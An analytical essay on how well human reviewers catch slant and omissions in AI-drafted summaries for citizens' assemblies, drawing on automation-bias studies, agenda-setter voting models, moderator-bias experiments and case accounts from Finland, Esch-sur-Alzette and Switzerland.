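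Physicians in the simulation sent dangerous drafts unedited, which seems hard to reconcile with the many drafts that went unused in New York. In the simulation, physicians saw every draft and were asked to deal with it, while a busy clinician can ignore a draft and type a reply. The New York software also produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many unused drafts may have been unnecessary rather than bad. People who discard drafts because they are too long or don't sound like them may still use one that reads well but is wrong.

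Some reviewers also mark a text down because of who they think wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with academic writing in German. Evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written over identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. Without labels, they struggled to tell human from AI writing. A panel with this prejudice would reject fair drafts, and its high rejection rate might look like rigour.

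### Why approval rates prove little

The share of drafts that reviewers approve doesn't show whether review works, though organisers may be tempted to publish it as evidence. Critics will suspect rubber-stamping if the share is close to 100%, and people may assume that reviewers are weeding out the bad drafts if it is 82%, but neither conclusion follows from the figure.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 200 of them are slanted. Each of the three reviewers below approves 820.

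| Reviewer | Slanted drafts stopped | Sound drafts stopped | Slanted drafts among the 820 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 50% of slanted drafts and 10% of sound ones | 100 | 80 | 100 (12%) |
| Rejects 18% of drafts at random | 36 | 144 | 164 (20%) |
| Stops 10% of slanted drafts and 20% of sound ones | 20 | 160 | 180 (22%) |

The general formula uses three quantities. Let *s* be the share of drafts that are slanted, *c* the share of slanted drafts that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer stops. The approval rate *A* is then

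*A* = *s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)

and the share of approved drafts that are slanted is

*s*(1 − *c*) / *A*

For the first reviewer, *A* is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the slanted share is 0.1 / 0.82, or about 12%.

When *c* equals *f*, the slanted share after review is still *s*. This is true of the second reviewer, who rejects 180 drafts but is still rubber-stamping in the sense used here, because approval doesn't depend on whether the draft is good.

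The third reviewer makes things worse than no review. This could be someone who shares the model's slant, and so finds the slanted drafts natural and some of the balanced ones unfair to their own side. Only a fairly strong bias would produce these numbers, but a milder one would still cancel much of the benefit of review.

A 100% approval rate is also consistent with good reviewing, since approving every draft was correct if all of them were sound. Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether reviewers did well, because *c* and *f* describe how reviewers treat slanted and sound drafts separately, and measuring them requires knowing which drafts were slanted. Biro and colleagues could measure how many errors physicians missed because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, whereas organisers of a real assembly usually have only the approvals.

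### From factual errors to slant

Most experiments on reviewing AI text use factual errors, because researchers can score them. Reviewers probably do worse with slant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can look up a drug name in seconds, but a facilitator checking whether a summary gives the right weight to trade and to disabled access has to reread the notes and then make a judgement that others may dispute.

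Two of the four errors planted in the patient messages also resembled omissions, since the drafts lacked a warning that the symptoms called for. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the missing ketoacidosis warning, although they are trained to recognise such symptoms. Facilitators have no comparable checklist of the views a summary must contain.

Recognising that a draft is poor may not be enough to correct it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians before and after they saw a language model's diagnosis. When the model's answer was biased, they tended to rate it neutrally or badly, but their own second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may just mean that a physician sensibly ignored the advice. But a facilitator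 could similarly sense that something is wrong with a summary without knowing what should replace it.

On the other hand, slant could be easier to catch than a clinical error if the people whose views a summary describes see the draft. They don't need medical training to judge it, they can often tell whether the summary treats them fairly, and they have a motive to complain if it doesn't. A facilitator who reviews the draft alone doesn't have this help.

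It is also unclear whether fluent writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. The flight simulator gave short instructions and the radiologists saw a category, so neither experiment involved persuasive prose. A well-written summary could increase the risk by giving reviewers reasons to agree, or reduce it because reading a paragraph takes more thought than obeying an instruction.

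Reviewers probably overlook omitted views and subtle differences in tone at higher rates than those found in medicine, but they may well overlook crude, loaded phrases less often.

### Whether it helps to have been in the room

The physicians in the messaging experiment had never met their fictitious patients. But a facilitator who sat through the discussion can check the draft against what they remember, as a doctor can with an AI-written note of a consultation that has just ended.

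*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of general practitioners in the UK, covers 141 current users of ambient AI software. Of these users, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer.

People who were present do find things to fix, and many fix a lot. But the survey counts only the errors that doctors noticed, and it can't show whether those who corrected little had better notes or checked less. In the same survey, 38% of users said the software made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. Assemblies are harder still for the software, because eight people at a table interrupt one another.

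*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than the physicians did with patient messages, and it shows that human review can work very well when errors are easy to notice. A misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, which alerts the reader to the error. The paper cautions that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

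Facilitators who heard the discussion should therefore catch invented or garbled claims about their own table more reliably than outsiders. They should also catch some omissions, particularly of points that caused an argument. They are less likely to notice if the draft omits a quiet remark about the pharmacy, made while they were watching the clock.

A facilitator who reads a clear, confident draft before trying to recall the discussion may also remember the discussion as the draft describes it. No study discussed here tests this with facilitators, but it would be consistent with the writing experiments in which an assistant's suggestions shifted people's opinions even when they accepted none of the suggestions.

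### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If review is this unreliable, requiring it could do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Green makes this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used in official decisions and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support.

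His second objection, which follows from the first, is that a policy requiring ineffective oversight gives a false sense of security and so helps agencies justify using a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. In an assembly, they would blame the facilitator who had ten minutes to approve a summary of 14 tables.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that case. By this standard, organisers who defend an AI draft by saying that a facilitator checked it would need evidence that facilitators catch slant. No known trial provides that evidence.

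Requiring proof before any use may be too strict for a first-draft summary. It would prevent the small trials that could produce the proof, and officials' own summaries have never had to pass such a test. Green's argument is about government decisions, often about people who never see how the algorithm treated them. Assembly members, by contrast, can read a draft and object while there is still time to change it. His objection applies more strongly to a summary that goes to a ministry with a facilitator's approval as its only check.

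## How review gives agenda power to the reviewer

A reviewer who approves every draft has no influence on what a group decides, but catching slant requires stopping or changing drafts, which affects which texts the group can adopt. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of influence since the 1970s, mostly in budget votes and legislatures. Their models help show how much influence each power a reviewer may hold gives them.

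### The setter and the status quo

The best-known model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). It fits American school districts where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. In the usual theory of elections, two candidates compete by moving towards the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Officials face no such competition when only they can make proposals, so residents have to choose between the proposed budget and what happens if it fails, even if they would prefer a different budget.

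Romer and Rosenthal call the officials the agenda setter and the fallback the status quo. They show that the worse the status quo is for voters, the more spending the setter can get them to approve. If a no vote would leave the schools with nothing, residents may approve a budget far above what the median resident wants.

Oregon offered a way to test this because each school district could levy a certain amount without a vote, and that amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916. The model predicts that districts with a low 1916 base would end up spending more than similar districts with a high one, because their voters had more to lose by rejecting a budget. The 1978 article proposes this test but doesn't report a result. It also concludes, oddly, that residents may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, since this weakens the threat of having no schools.

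A reviewer of AI drafts becomes an agenda setter when the group can only accept or refuse what the reviewer passes on. If the group refuses, the status quo remains, which may be the existing law or the absence of a joint statement. On the last afternoon of an assembly, members may feel that ending without a statement would waste several weekends, so they may accept a text they would have refused at the start.

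### A worked example

Suppose a group is deciding how strictly its town should restrict cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The status quo is 20, and the median member wants 50. A language model drafts a proposal at 60, but the reviewer wants 35. Everyone prefers the option closest to their own position, and a simple majority decides.

Members will accept anything from 20 to 80. The median member is 30 points from the status quo, so any proposal within 30 points of 50 is at least as good for that person. If the median member prefers a stricter proposal to the status quo, so does everyone who wants stricter rules than the median member does, and together they form a majority. With the median at *m* and the status quo at *s*, a proposal *x* passes if

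|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*s* − *m*|

where members who are indifferent vote yes. The reviewer's powers then lead to very different results.

| What the reviewer may do | What the group adopts | Distance from the median member |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review) | 60 | 10 |
| Approve or block the draft | 20 | 30 |
| Rewrite the draft | 35 | 15 |
| Choose among drafts at 45, 60 and 75 | 45 | 5 |
| Anything, if members may then amend freely | 50 | 0 |

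Suppose the status quo is 20, an AI draft proposes 60, and the reviewer prefers 35. Without review, members choose 60 over 20. A reviewer who can only approve or block the draft will block it, because 20 is closer to 35 than 60 is. A reviewer who can rewrite the draft will propose 35, which members accept because they prefer it to 20. A reviewer who must choose among several drafts will pick 45, the closest to 35. If members can amend whatever they receive, someone will propose 50, which no other position can beat in a majority vote.

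The veto did the most damage here, although it sounds like the most modest power. It left the outcome three times as far from the median member's preferred outcome as no review did. Blocking a fixed draft can never help the median member in this model, because members would themselves vote down anything worse than the status quo.

A veto is useful only if the reviewer notices something that members miss. Suppose the draft appears to be at 60 but contains a clause that would make its real effect 85. Members would adopt it by mistake. A reviewer who blocked it would leave them at 20, which is 30 points from the median instead of 35. But the evidence so far gives little reason to assume that reviewers are better informed than members about slant.

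Rewriting helps the median member whenever the reviewer is closer to the median than the draft is. The reviewer at 35 made the draft at 60 worse for the median member, but a reviewer at 45 would have improved it. Members' votes limit the reviewer only loosely. A reviewer who wanted 95 could get 80, and one who wanted 10 could get nothing below 20.

The limit tightens as the status quo improves. If the status quo were 45, members would accept only proposals between 45 and 55. Organisers can therefore reduce a reviewer's power by restoring the members' own last version when they reject the reviewer's text, instead of leaving them with nothing. The reviewer can then make only changes that a majority prefers to that version.

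The good result from choosing among drafts was partly luck. With drafts at 45, 60 and 75, the reviewer chose 45, which members would also have chosen. If the drafts had been at 38, 52 and 66, the reviewer would have chosen 38 and members 52.

### Closed gates and repeated drafts

The point at which the reviewer can reject a proposal also matters. *Gatekeeping*, a paper on the rules of committees and legislatures, compares a traditional veto with gatekeeping, the right to enforce the status quo by moving first. It finds gatekeeping Pareto inferior, meaning that a traditional veto would leave someone better off and nobody worse off.

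For example, suppose the reviewer now wants 30 on the same scale, and members may freely amend any draft they receive. They will change it to 50, which is 20 points from the reviewer's position. The status quo is only 10 points from that position, so the reviewer withholds every draft.

Now suppose the reviewer can veto only the finished text. Members who know this can offer 39, which both the reviewer and the median member prefer to 20. It is nine points from the reviewer's preferred outcome instead of ten, and 11 points from the median member's instead of 30. A facilitator has this kind of veto when signing off a text that members have already amended, but is a gatekeeper when deciding whether a draft reaches the tables at all.

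A veto can also affect drafts even if the reviewer never uses it. If organisers know that the reviewer at 35 will block anything above 50, they may tell the model to aim lower. The reviewer's record would then show no rejections, although the reviewer had influenced every draft.

Sending a draft back seems weaker than rewriting it, but the difference shrinks if the reviewer can do it as often as they like. Suppose the model's drafts fall evenly between 30 and 90, so that one in six lands within five points of 35. The chance of getting at least one such draft in ten attempts is

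1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

A reviewer can discard AI drafts until one suits them, then approve it unchanged. A record of the reviewer's edits would be blank, and only a record of the discarded drafts would show the reviewer's influence.

### What the model assumes

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what every voter wants, that everyone votes, and that there is a single vote on a single question. Facilitators know less about their groups, so they may misjudge the members and write a text that they reject. This risk probably makes many reviewers more cautious than the example suggests.

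But real members also know less than those in the example, who can see exactly where each proposal lies on the scale. A slanted text may look closer to a member's position than it is, which lets the reviewer choose from a wider range than 20 to 80.

In the model, the setter also has a goal. Romer and Rosenthal were thinking of people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. A facilitator may have no opinion about cars, but the logic still applies to whatever the facilitator wants, such as a short text or one that nobody refuses to sign.

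A group can also require more than a simple majority. If 80% of members must approve and a fifth of them want 40 or less, the strictest proposal that can pass is about 60 instead of 80. This restrains a reviewer who wants a strict plan but not one who prefers the status quo, because a higher threshold makes every change harder to pass.

Agenda control also has advantages. Romer and Rosenthal point out that it always produces a decision and seems to require little time and effort, whereas open competition between proposals may never produce one. A tired group might reasonably prefer a text that is 15 points off to another evening of amendments.

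### Several issues at once

Free amendment brought the group to 50 because there was only one scale. Most group statements cover several issues, so there may be no position that beats all the others. Suppose three groups of equal size must divide a transport budget of 100 between buses, cycling and disabled parking. Each group votes for any change that gives its own cause more.

| Current plan (buses, cycling, parking) | Proposed change | Who votes for it |
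|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 50, 50, 0 | The bus and cycling groups |
| 50, 50, 0 | 60, 0, 40 | The bus and parking groups |
| 60, 0, 40 | 0, 20, 80 | The cycling and parking groups |

Two thirds of the members back each change. Yet the bus and cycling groups, who also make up two thirds of the members, both prefer the original plan to the final one. Whoever chooses which amendments to put to a vote, and when to stop, could steer the money to parking this way without losing a vote.

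When a statement covers several issues, a reviewer can also attach an unpopular proposal to a popular one. If members badly want a new bus route and mildly dislike a parking charge, they may accept a statement that contains both. Voting on each recommendation separately, as in the Finnish assembly, removes most of this power, though someone still has to decide where one recommendation ends and the next begins.

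The order of questions can decide the result even when there are only three options. On Market Street, nine residents wanted full closure, seven wanted none and four wanted it only at weekends. Weekend closure would have won a direct vote against either alternative. Suppose the facilitator begins by asking whether the rule should be the same every day. The 16 residents who want full closure or none say yes, which eliminates weekend closure. If its four supporters then split evenly between the remaining options, full closure wins by 11 to 9.

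If the facilitator had begun by asking whether to close the street at all, 13 residents would have said yes. Weekend closure would then have beaten full closure, also by 11 to 9. Neither opening question sounds slanted, so someone checking the wording would have no reason to object.

Residents could protect themselves by thinking ahead. If the seven who want the street open realise that a uniform rule will lead to full closure, they can join the four in voting against it. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which an agenda setter is close to a dictator if people vote sincerely at every step, but has considerably less power if they vote strategically. However, that literature had considered only one type of agenda. Setters have more influence, even over strategic voters, when they can use every type that common parliamentary practice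 allows. Assembly members are probably less strategic than legislators, since they have only just met and may not know how the others will vote.

### Committees, chairs and moderators

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) provides some of the evidence that agendas matter in practice. The research began when Plott and Levine's flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

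The experiments reported in *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) leave little doubt, according to the paper, that the order in which a committee eliminates options can largely determine its choice. But they severely restricted conversation between members. An assembly talks for days, which gives members time to notice that a procedure is working against them.

Groups don't always punish a chair who takes advantage of them. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, laboratory committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, and chairs who controlled the order arranged it in their own favour. Members punished this only weakly, because chairs returned other people's support more often than ordinary members did. Assembly members may similarly forgive a lot from a facilitator who has been helpful all weekend.

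The most direct test of biased moderators took place in a politics course at Yale in 2007. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, let 107 students decide by binding vote how the course would assess them. The students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, discussed the options in 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student. In randomly selected groups, the moderator read out three short arguments for one option and nodded or shook their head as students spoke. In the other groups, the moderator stayed neutral.

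When moderators were neutral, 17% of students voted for an assignment that included one long paper instead of three short ones, compared with about 38% when moderators argued for the long paper. In a later discussion about exams, support for the popular option was about 20 percentage points lower when moderators argued against it. Moderators who argued for the already popular option had smaller effects, which were weakly significant at best. There was little room for a larger effect, since at least 83% of students with neutral moderators had voted for the popular option.

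These effects are large for three scripted remarks, but each is based on only about 30 students with biased moderators, so 20 percentage points is five to seven votes. Spada and Vreeland also treated the students as statistically independent because they had assigned them to groups at random. But students in the same group heard the same moderator and one another's arguments, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

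The experiment also can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the argument that came with it. One script included the argument that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one, which might have changed some students' minds no matter who said it. A reviewer's influence is more concerning if it comes from the role than if it comes from a good argument that members can judge for themselves.

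A rule about taking turns had nearly as much effect as a biased moderator. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone speaks twice. In the first discussion, support for the less popular option was 17 points higher under this rule, but the rule had no significant effect in the second. A facilitator could adopt the rule in good faith without knowing which side it would help.

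A national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe provides evidence from outside the university. Spada and Vreeland describe a study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) of the consultation's discussions about the country's economic priorities. The organisers drew the discussion leaders at random from a group of civil society figures and public officials. Differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own views.

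This estimate needs some caution because the researchers asked leaders for their preferences a week after the discussions, when the groups might have influenced the leaders instead. Differences between leaders can also account for some variation by chance alone, particularly when each has led only a few groups. Still, the random assignment makes it hard to argue that leaders simply had groups that already agreed with them.

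Other studies have found little or no effect. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues that compared active with passive moderators and found no robust differences in participants' policy views. Those moderators never expressed opinions. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how to use revenue from newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation changed some of their views, such as increasing support for independent oversight, but the researchers found no evidence of facilitator effects.

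The Tanzanian result is good news for organisers, but researchers usually look for facilitator effects by comparing groups that had different facilitators. If all the facilitators leaned the same way, perhaps because they had the same training, their influence would not show up as a difference between groups.

Experts and staff can influence a group before any draft exists. *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (Lang 2009) examines expert influence and members' autonomy in British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform. An earlier study of the same assembly, *But Is It for Real?* (Lang 2007), concludes that citizens' real power depends partly on the constraints of the setting and partly on how their interests and arguments develop during the process. A case study like this can't give an effect size, but it points to a gap in the setter model, which takes the median member's position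 of 50 as given. If briefings have already moved the median from 50 to 40, a free vote will lead to 40 without revealing the change.

These studies suggest that discussion leaders can shift a group's decision by voicing a preference, and that leaders who keep their opinions to themselves have much less detectable effect. None of the studies examined a reviewer who edits a text before the group sees it. Such a reviewer doesn't have to argue for a preference, and members may not know the reviewer has one.

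### Whether professional norms are enough

Professional facilitators could reply that they are trained not to take sides. The Tanzanian result supports them, and so does the contrast with places where norms of neutrality are weak. Spada sat in on the weekly meetings of a participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The moderators interrupted and shouted, and warned participants who criticised the city government that their projects would get no funding. Few people would expect trained facilitators at a citizens' assembly to do that.

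Norms of neutrality mostly apply to what a facilitator says about the issue, though, and reviewing a draft involves choices they don't settle. For example, two equally neutral facilitators could disagree about whether a half-page summary of the Market Street discussion should mention the pharmacy, and whichever of them reviews the draft decides what the group reads.

Training may also give moderators new preferences. Spada and Vreeland suggest that many professional moderators favour consensus because they have studied conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that practices such as framing, clustering and "time compression" make the results of citizens' assemblies and similar forums look tidy. A reviewer who likes agreement might well approve a summary that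 had lost its critical questions, as ChatGPT's list did in Finland, and consider it an improvement.

Participants' trust is a poor check on the reviewer's power. The students in the 2026 Finnish experiment rated their facilitators as highly impartial, but they could judge only the behaviour they saw. In Ireland in 2017, members could complain about the chair's emphasis because she had spoken in front of them. If she had softened a sentence in a draft the night before, they would not have known. So norms probably restrain what facilitators say in the room more than how they edit a text in private.

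Spada and Vreeland recommend further precautions, including warning participants that moderators can influence them and asking moderators about their own preferences beforehand. Where the stakes are high, organisers could have moderators with opposing views work together. They could also assign moderators at random, which would make them harder for outside interests to target and might balance out their biases. The Yale experiment didn't test any of these measures. The idea of balancing biases is still useful because it points to a major difference between human reviewers and a language model.

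### One reviewer in the room or one model everywhere

A biased model can affect every assembly that uses it, whereas a biased facilitator affects only one group or assembly. Suppose 100 assemblies each have a different reviewer, who pulls the result away from the median on the 100-point scale. The pulls average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the reviewers are independent, their pulls largely cancel out, and the average pull across all 100 assemblies has a standard deviation of only one point.

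Now suppose the assemblies adopt drafts from one model that shifts every result three points in the same direction. Members of any single assembly would hardly notice, and most of them would be better off than with a typical human reviewer. But the average result would also shift by three points, and a government that commissions many assemblies would receive advice with the same lean each time.

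Human reviewers aren't fully independent, however. If the correlation between any two reviewers' pulls is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average across *n* assemblies is

σ √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation for one reviewer. With σ at 10, *n* at 100 and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to 3.3 points, about as large as the model's pull. A slight shared leaning among facilitators is therefore enough to cancel most of the advantage of having many of them. Schritt describes Democracy R&D, an expert network created in 2018, as the most important player in promoting and harmonising such forums. Common standards have obvious benefits, but they may also give facilitators in different countries the same habits.

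Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for real facilitators or models, so the figures only illustrate how the comparison works. There is slight evidence that machine drafting can lean consistently in one direction. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, two AI facilitators with different instructions both moved money away from the same charity. Two facilitators in one study can't establish a general pattern, but a shared bias of this kind wouldn't cancel out.

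Members can challenge a facilitator more easily than a model because they can see who the facilitator is, ask for reasons and request someone else. But a model is easier to test, since researchers can run it on 1,000 sets of opinions before any assembly uses it and measure which views it tends to leave out. No facilitator could review 1,000 discussions for a test. The results apply only to that version of the model with those instructions, and a company may replace the model between assemblies.

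People choose the model and write its instructions, so much of the agenda power lies with them, and it would be misleading to treat the model as an independent agenda setter. The Finnish organisers' instructions to ChatGPT probably did more to determine the first set of questions than anything a facilitator did that day. When a local facilitator reviews the draft, some of this power returns to a person whom members can question.

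Adding human reviewers to a widely used model therefore involves a trade-off. If the reviewers approve nearly everything, the model's slant remains in every assembly. If they rewrite freely, they bring back their own leanings, which on the figures above would usually be larger than the model's slant in any one assembly. An unchecked reviewer is the greater concern for a town holding a single assembly, but a national government using the same system for dozens of assemblies has more reason to worry about the model.

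Free amendment protects members against both on a single issue, as in the worked example, where the group reached 50 whatever the draft contained. But free amendment takes more time than most schedules allow, and it works only if members realise the draft needs changing.

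## When participants do the checking

The two Market Street residents who brought up the pharmacy can tell without anyone's notes that a summary leaves it out. But they have to see the draft, have time to read it and be willing to object in front of their neighbours.

### Authors reviewing their own ideas

In the simplest arrangement, each person checks the AI's version of their own contribution. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026), in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, tried this during an online dialogue in autumn 2023. Eighteen people, including AI developers and specialists in policy and ethics, proposed ways for humanity to protect itself from harm caused by AI. Twelve of them agreed to let ChatGPT-4 rewrite the explanation of one of their ideas. The instructions were to make the text more specific, measurable, relevant and "assignable" (clear about who should act). Participants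 could use as much of the result as they liked.

Seven of the 12 said the rewrite had improved their text "a lot" or more, and the other five said "somewhat" or "not at all". The paper's abstract puts the sceptics at one third, though five of 12 is 42%. Eleven people rated ChatGPT highly for making their idea more measurable, but six thought it hadn't made the idea any more specific. The scale had no option for saying the text had got worse.

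Participants' edits are more informative than their ratings. In the first two published examples, ChatGPT's version left out the author's explanation, and the author put it back. Laouris and colleagues attribute the omission to their own instructions, which didn't ask ChatGPT to keep the explanation. These examples are rare direct evidence of reviewers restoring something an AI had dropped. Nobody recorded this kind of correction in Finland. However, ChatGPT had dropped the whole explanation, which is among the easiest omissions to spot.

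The organisers also asked how participants would want to use ChatGPT in future dialogues. Seven were happy for organisers to run their ideas through it and return a version to "review, correct and approve", while five preferred to use it themselves. Every option on the form involved ChatGPT, so the answers give only limited support to the abstract's claim that the sceptics still endorsed AI revisions. Laouris and colleagues accept that some participants may have reviewed the suggestions passively. The participants were also experts working at their own pace on a subject they knew, so their task was easier than it would be for assembly members at the end of a long day.

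### A phone on every table

The 2026 citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette asked the members at each table to check AI text together. The city invited 10,000 residents, 551 registered, and the organisers selected 40 members. The members met seven times between March and June to discuss how Esch could rethink its public spaces to strengthen community life. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) explains how the small groups worked.

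1. Each facilitator scanned a QR code to open Dembrane's software on a phone, which then lay in the middle of the table.
2. The software transcribed the conversation in the table's language without identifying the speakers. Members could pause it to say something off the record.
3. After the discussion, the software produced an analysis of the transcript.
4. Members and facilitators checked the analysis together and used a "verify" feature to edit anything the software had misrepresented or misunderstood.
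5. The groups used the analyses, translated where necessary, to report back to the whole assembly at the end of the session.

Members read the analysis at a good time, soon after they had spoken and before other tables relied on it. They read it alongside people who had heard the same conversation.

Protecting members' privacy made some faults harder to catch, though. A transcript that doesn't identify speakers can't show whether five people made a point or one person made it five times, so the software could easily misjudge how many people held a view. Remarks made while the recording was paused are missing from the transcript. In both cases, the only check is what the members remember.

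The assembly's *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) gives no count of the analyses that members changed and no examples of corrections. It is therefore unclear whether the tables rewrote much of the text or approved it with little scrutiny.

The published accounts also differ on who did the reviewing. DemocracyNext says members and facilitators checked together, Chwalisz and colleagues call the summaries "facilitator-reviewed", and according to the final report, the facilitation team reviewed and validated all AI-assisted outputs. These accounts could all be true if facilitators checked again after the members had finished, which would mean the facilitators had the final say.

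Everyone who has published these accounts worked on the assembly or the software. Anton and Thielen work for Snakke & Co., the firm that ran the sessions, and DemocracyNext helped design them. One of Dembrane's founders monitored the tables with the lead facilitator, and another co-wrote the paper by Chwalisz and colleagues. The University of Luxembourg is responsible for an independent evaluation, which could supply the missing count if the software kept the unedited version of each analysis.

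### After the tables had finished

Participants can check only the conversation at their own table. Suppose an assembly has eight tables of five, and one person at each table briefly mentions public toilets. The members of each table might reasonably decide that toilets were a minor point and approve an analysis that leaves them out. The merged summary would then omit something that eight of the 40 members had raised, even though nobody had made a mistake in checking.

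In Esch, much of the merging took place between sessions. Members had produced 91 "guiding ideas", which became four themes and then 30 "drafting ideas" for the groups to develop into recommendations. According to Anton and Thielen, the clustering was meant to organise ideas, not to eliminate them. They don't say who cut the list to 30 or whether AI helped, though the team used Dembrane to look for themes and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help with structuring and drafting.

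A member who wanted to know whether an idea had survived would have needed a list matching each of the 30 to the ideas behind it, and the report doesn't include one. The starting number of 91 is also hard to trace, because the report lists 31, 32 and 24 idea cards for the three sessions, which total 87. Perhaps some cards held more than one idea.

In the fifth session, groups reviewed one another's draft recommendations. In the sixth, members moved between stations, reading comments from the city administration and adding their own. This addressed the problem of members seeing only their own table's work, but it came after the cut from 91 to 30. A member visiting another group's station could point out a vague sentence, but would have had trouble noticing that an idea was missing if they hadn't heard the group discuss it.

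The text also seems to have changed after members approved it, since the report contains two versions. Members voted for an annual community meeting that would rotate between neighbourhoods. In the paragraph above the voting table, the proposal is instead a survey every two years, run with a professional body such as the national statistics office. Members had also dropped a proposal to compare people's sense of insecurity with recorded incidents, yet the report's suggested "first step" is to define the method for that comparison.

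The report also includes a warning that two other measures shouldn't be presented as adopted "unless confirmed elsewhere", which reads like a note from one drafter to another. The report doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote these passages, and people make such mistakes without AI too. An official could spot the differences by checking the prose against the voting tables printed beside it, but one in a hurry might start planning a survey that members hadn't voted for.

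The 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland controlled its wording much more closely. Its 40 members deliberated without using AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), so no model merged their proposals. Groups argued over which of eight clusters of issues to combine, and the whole assembly settled on five. On the last day, editors adjusted the wording on a large screen while participants watched.

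The Swiss report prints the approved wording unchanged and states that members approved only the French version. An assembly could correct an AI draft on a screen in the same way, but it would take patience because the Swiss members had 20 proposals to finish and those in Esch voted on 73 measures.

### How many people a panel needs

If the whole assembly can't read every draft, organisers may give the job to a few members. A small panel can easily contain nobody who holds a particular view. If a share *p* of a large pool holds the view and organisers draw *n* people at random, the chance of missing it completely is

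(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 30% and *n* at 5, this is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

| Share of the pool holding the view | Chance that a panel of five has no holder | Chance that a panel of nine has no holder | Panel needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 4% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 39% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 63% | 59 |

Nine people may therefore be enough for a view held by almost a third of the assembly, but not for the kind of view that summaries tend to leave out. On Market Street, two of the 20 residents need the pharmacy. A random panel would include neither of them 55% of the time if it had five members, and 29% of the time if it had nine.

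Having one person on the panel who holds the view may not be enough either, because that person may keep quiet if no one else shares it. When 30% of the pool holds the view, a panel of nine includes at least two people who hold it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for a panel of five. If the panel decides by majority, someone who does speak up for the pharmacy can still be outvoted four to one.

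These figures assume a random draw, but reviewing is extra work and organisers may have to rely on volunteers, which can change the makeup of the group. In the Swiss assembly, 11.2% of people who answered the initial survey placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10), compared with 6.8% of those willing to attend for four days. Weighted selection raised the share to 8.1% in the final group, or three of the 37 members who gave their position. A random panel of five drawn from those 37 would have a 64% chance of including none of the three. If reviewers volunteered instead, right-wing members could be even less likely to be included.

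Organisers could instead choose the panel by opinion, for example by taking two people from each of the three Market Street camps. Every camp would then have a reader, but the pharmacy's two supporters might not, because they are a minority among the seven residents who want the street left open. Whoever sorts people into camps also decides which disagreements count, and so gains some of the power over the agenda that the panel was supposed to spread. Showing the draft to all 20 residents avoids both problems, if they have time to read it.

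### Volunteers who rate AI-written notes

The largest trial of ordinary people reviewing AI text is taking place on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate these notes. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that an algorithm places raters along a spectrum of opinion according to their past ratings. A note needs support from different parts of that spectrum, so one side can't publish it merely by outnumbering the other, as a majority on a small panel could.

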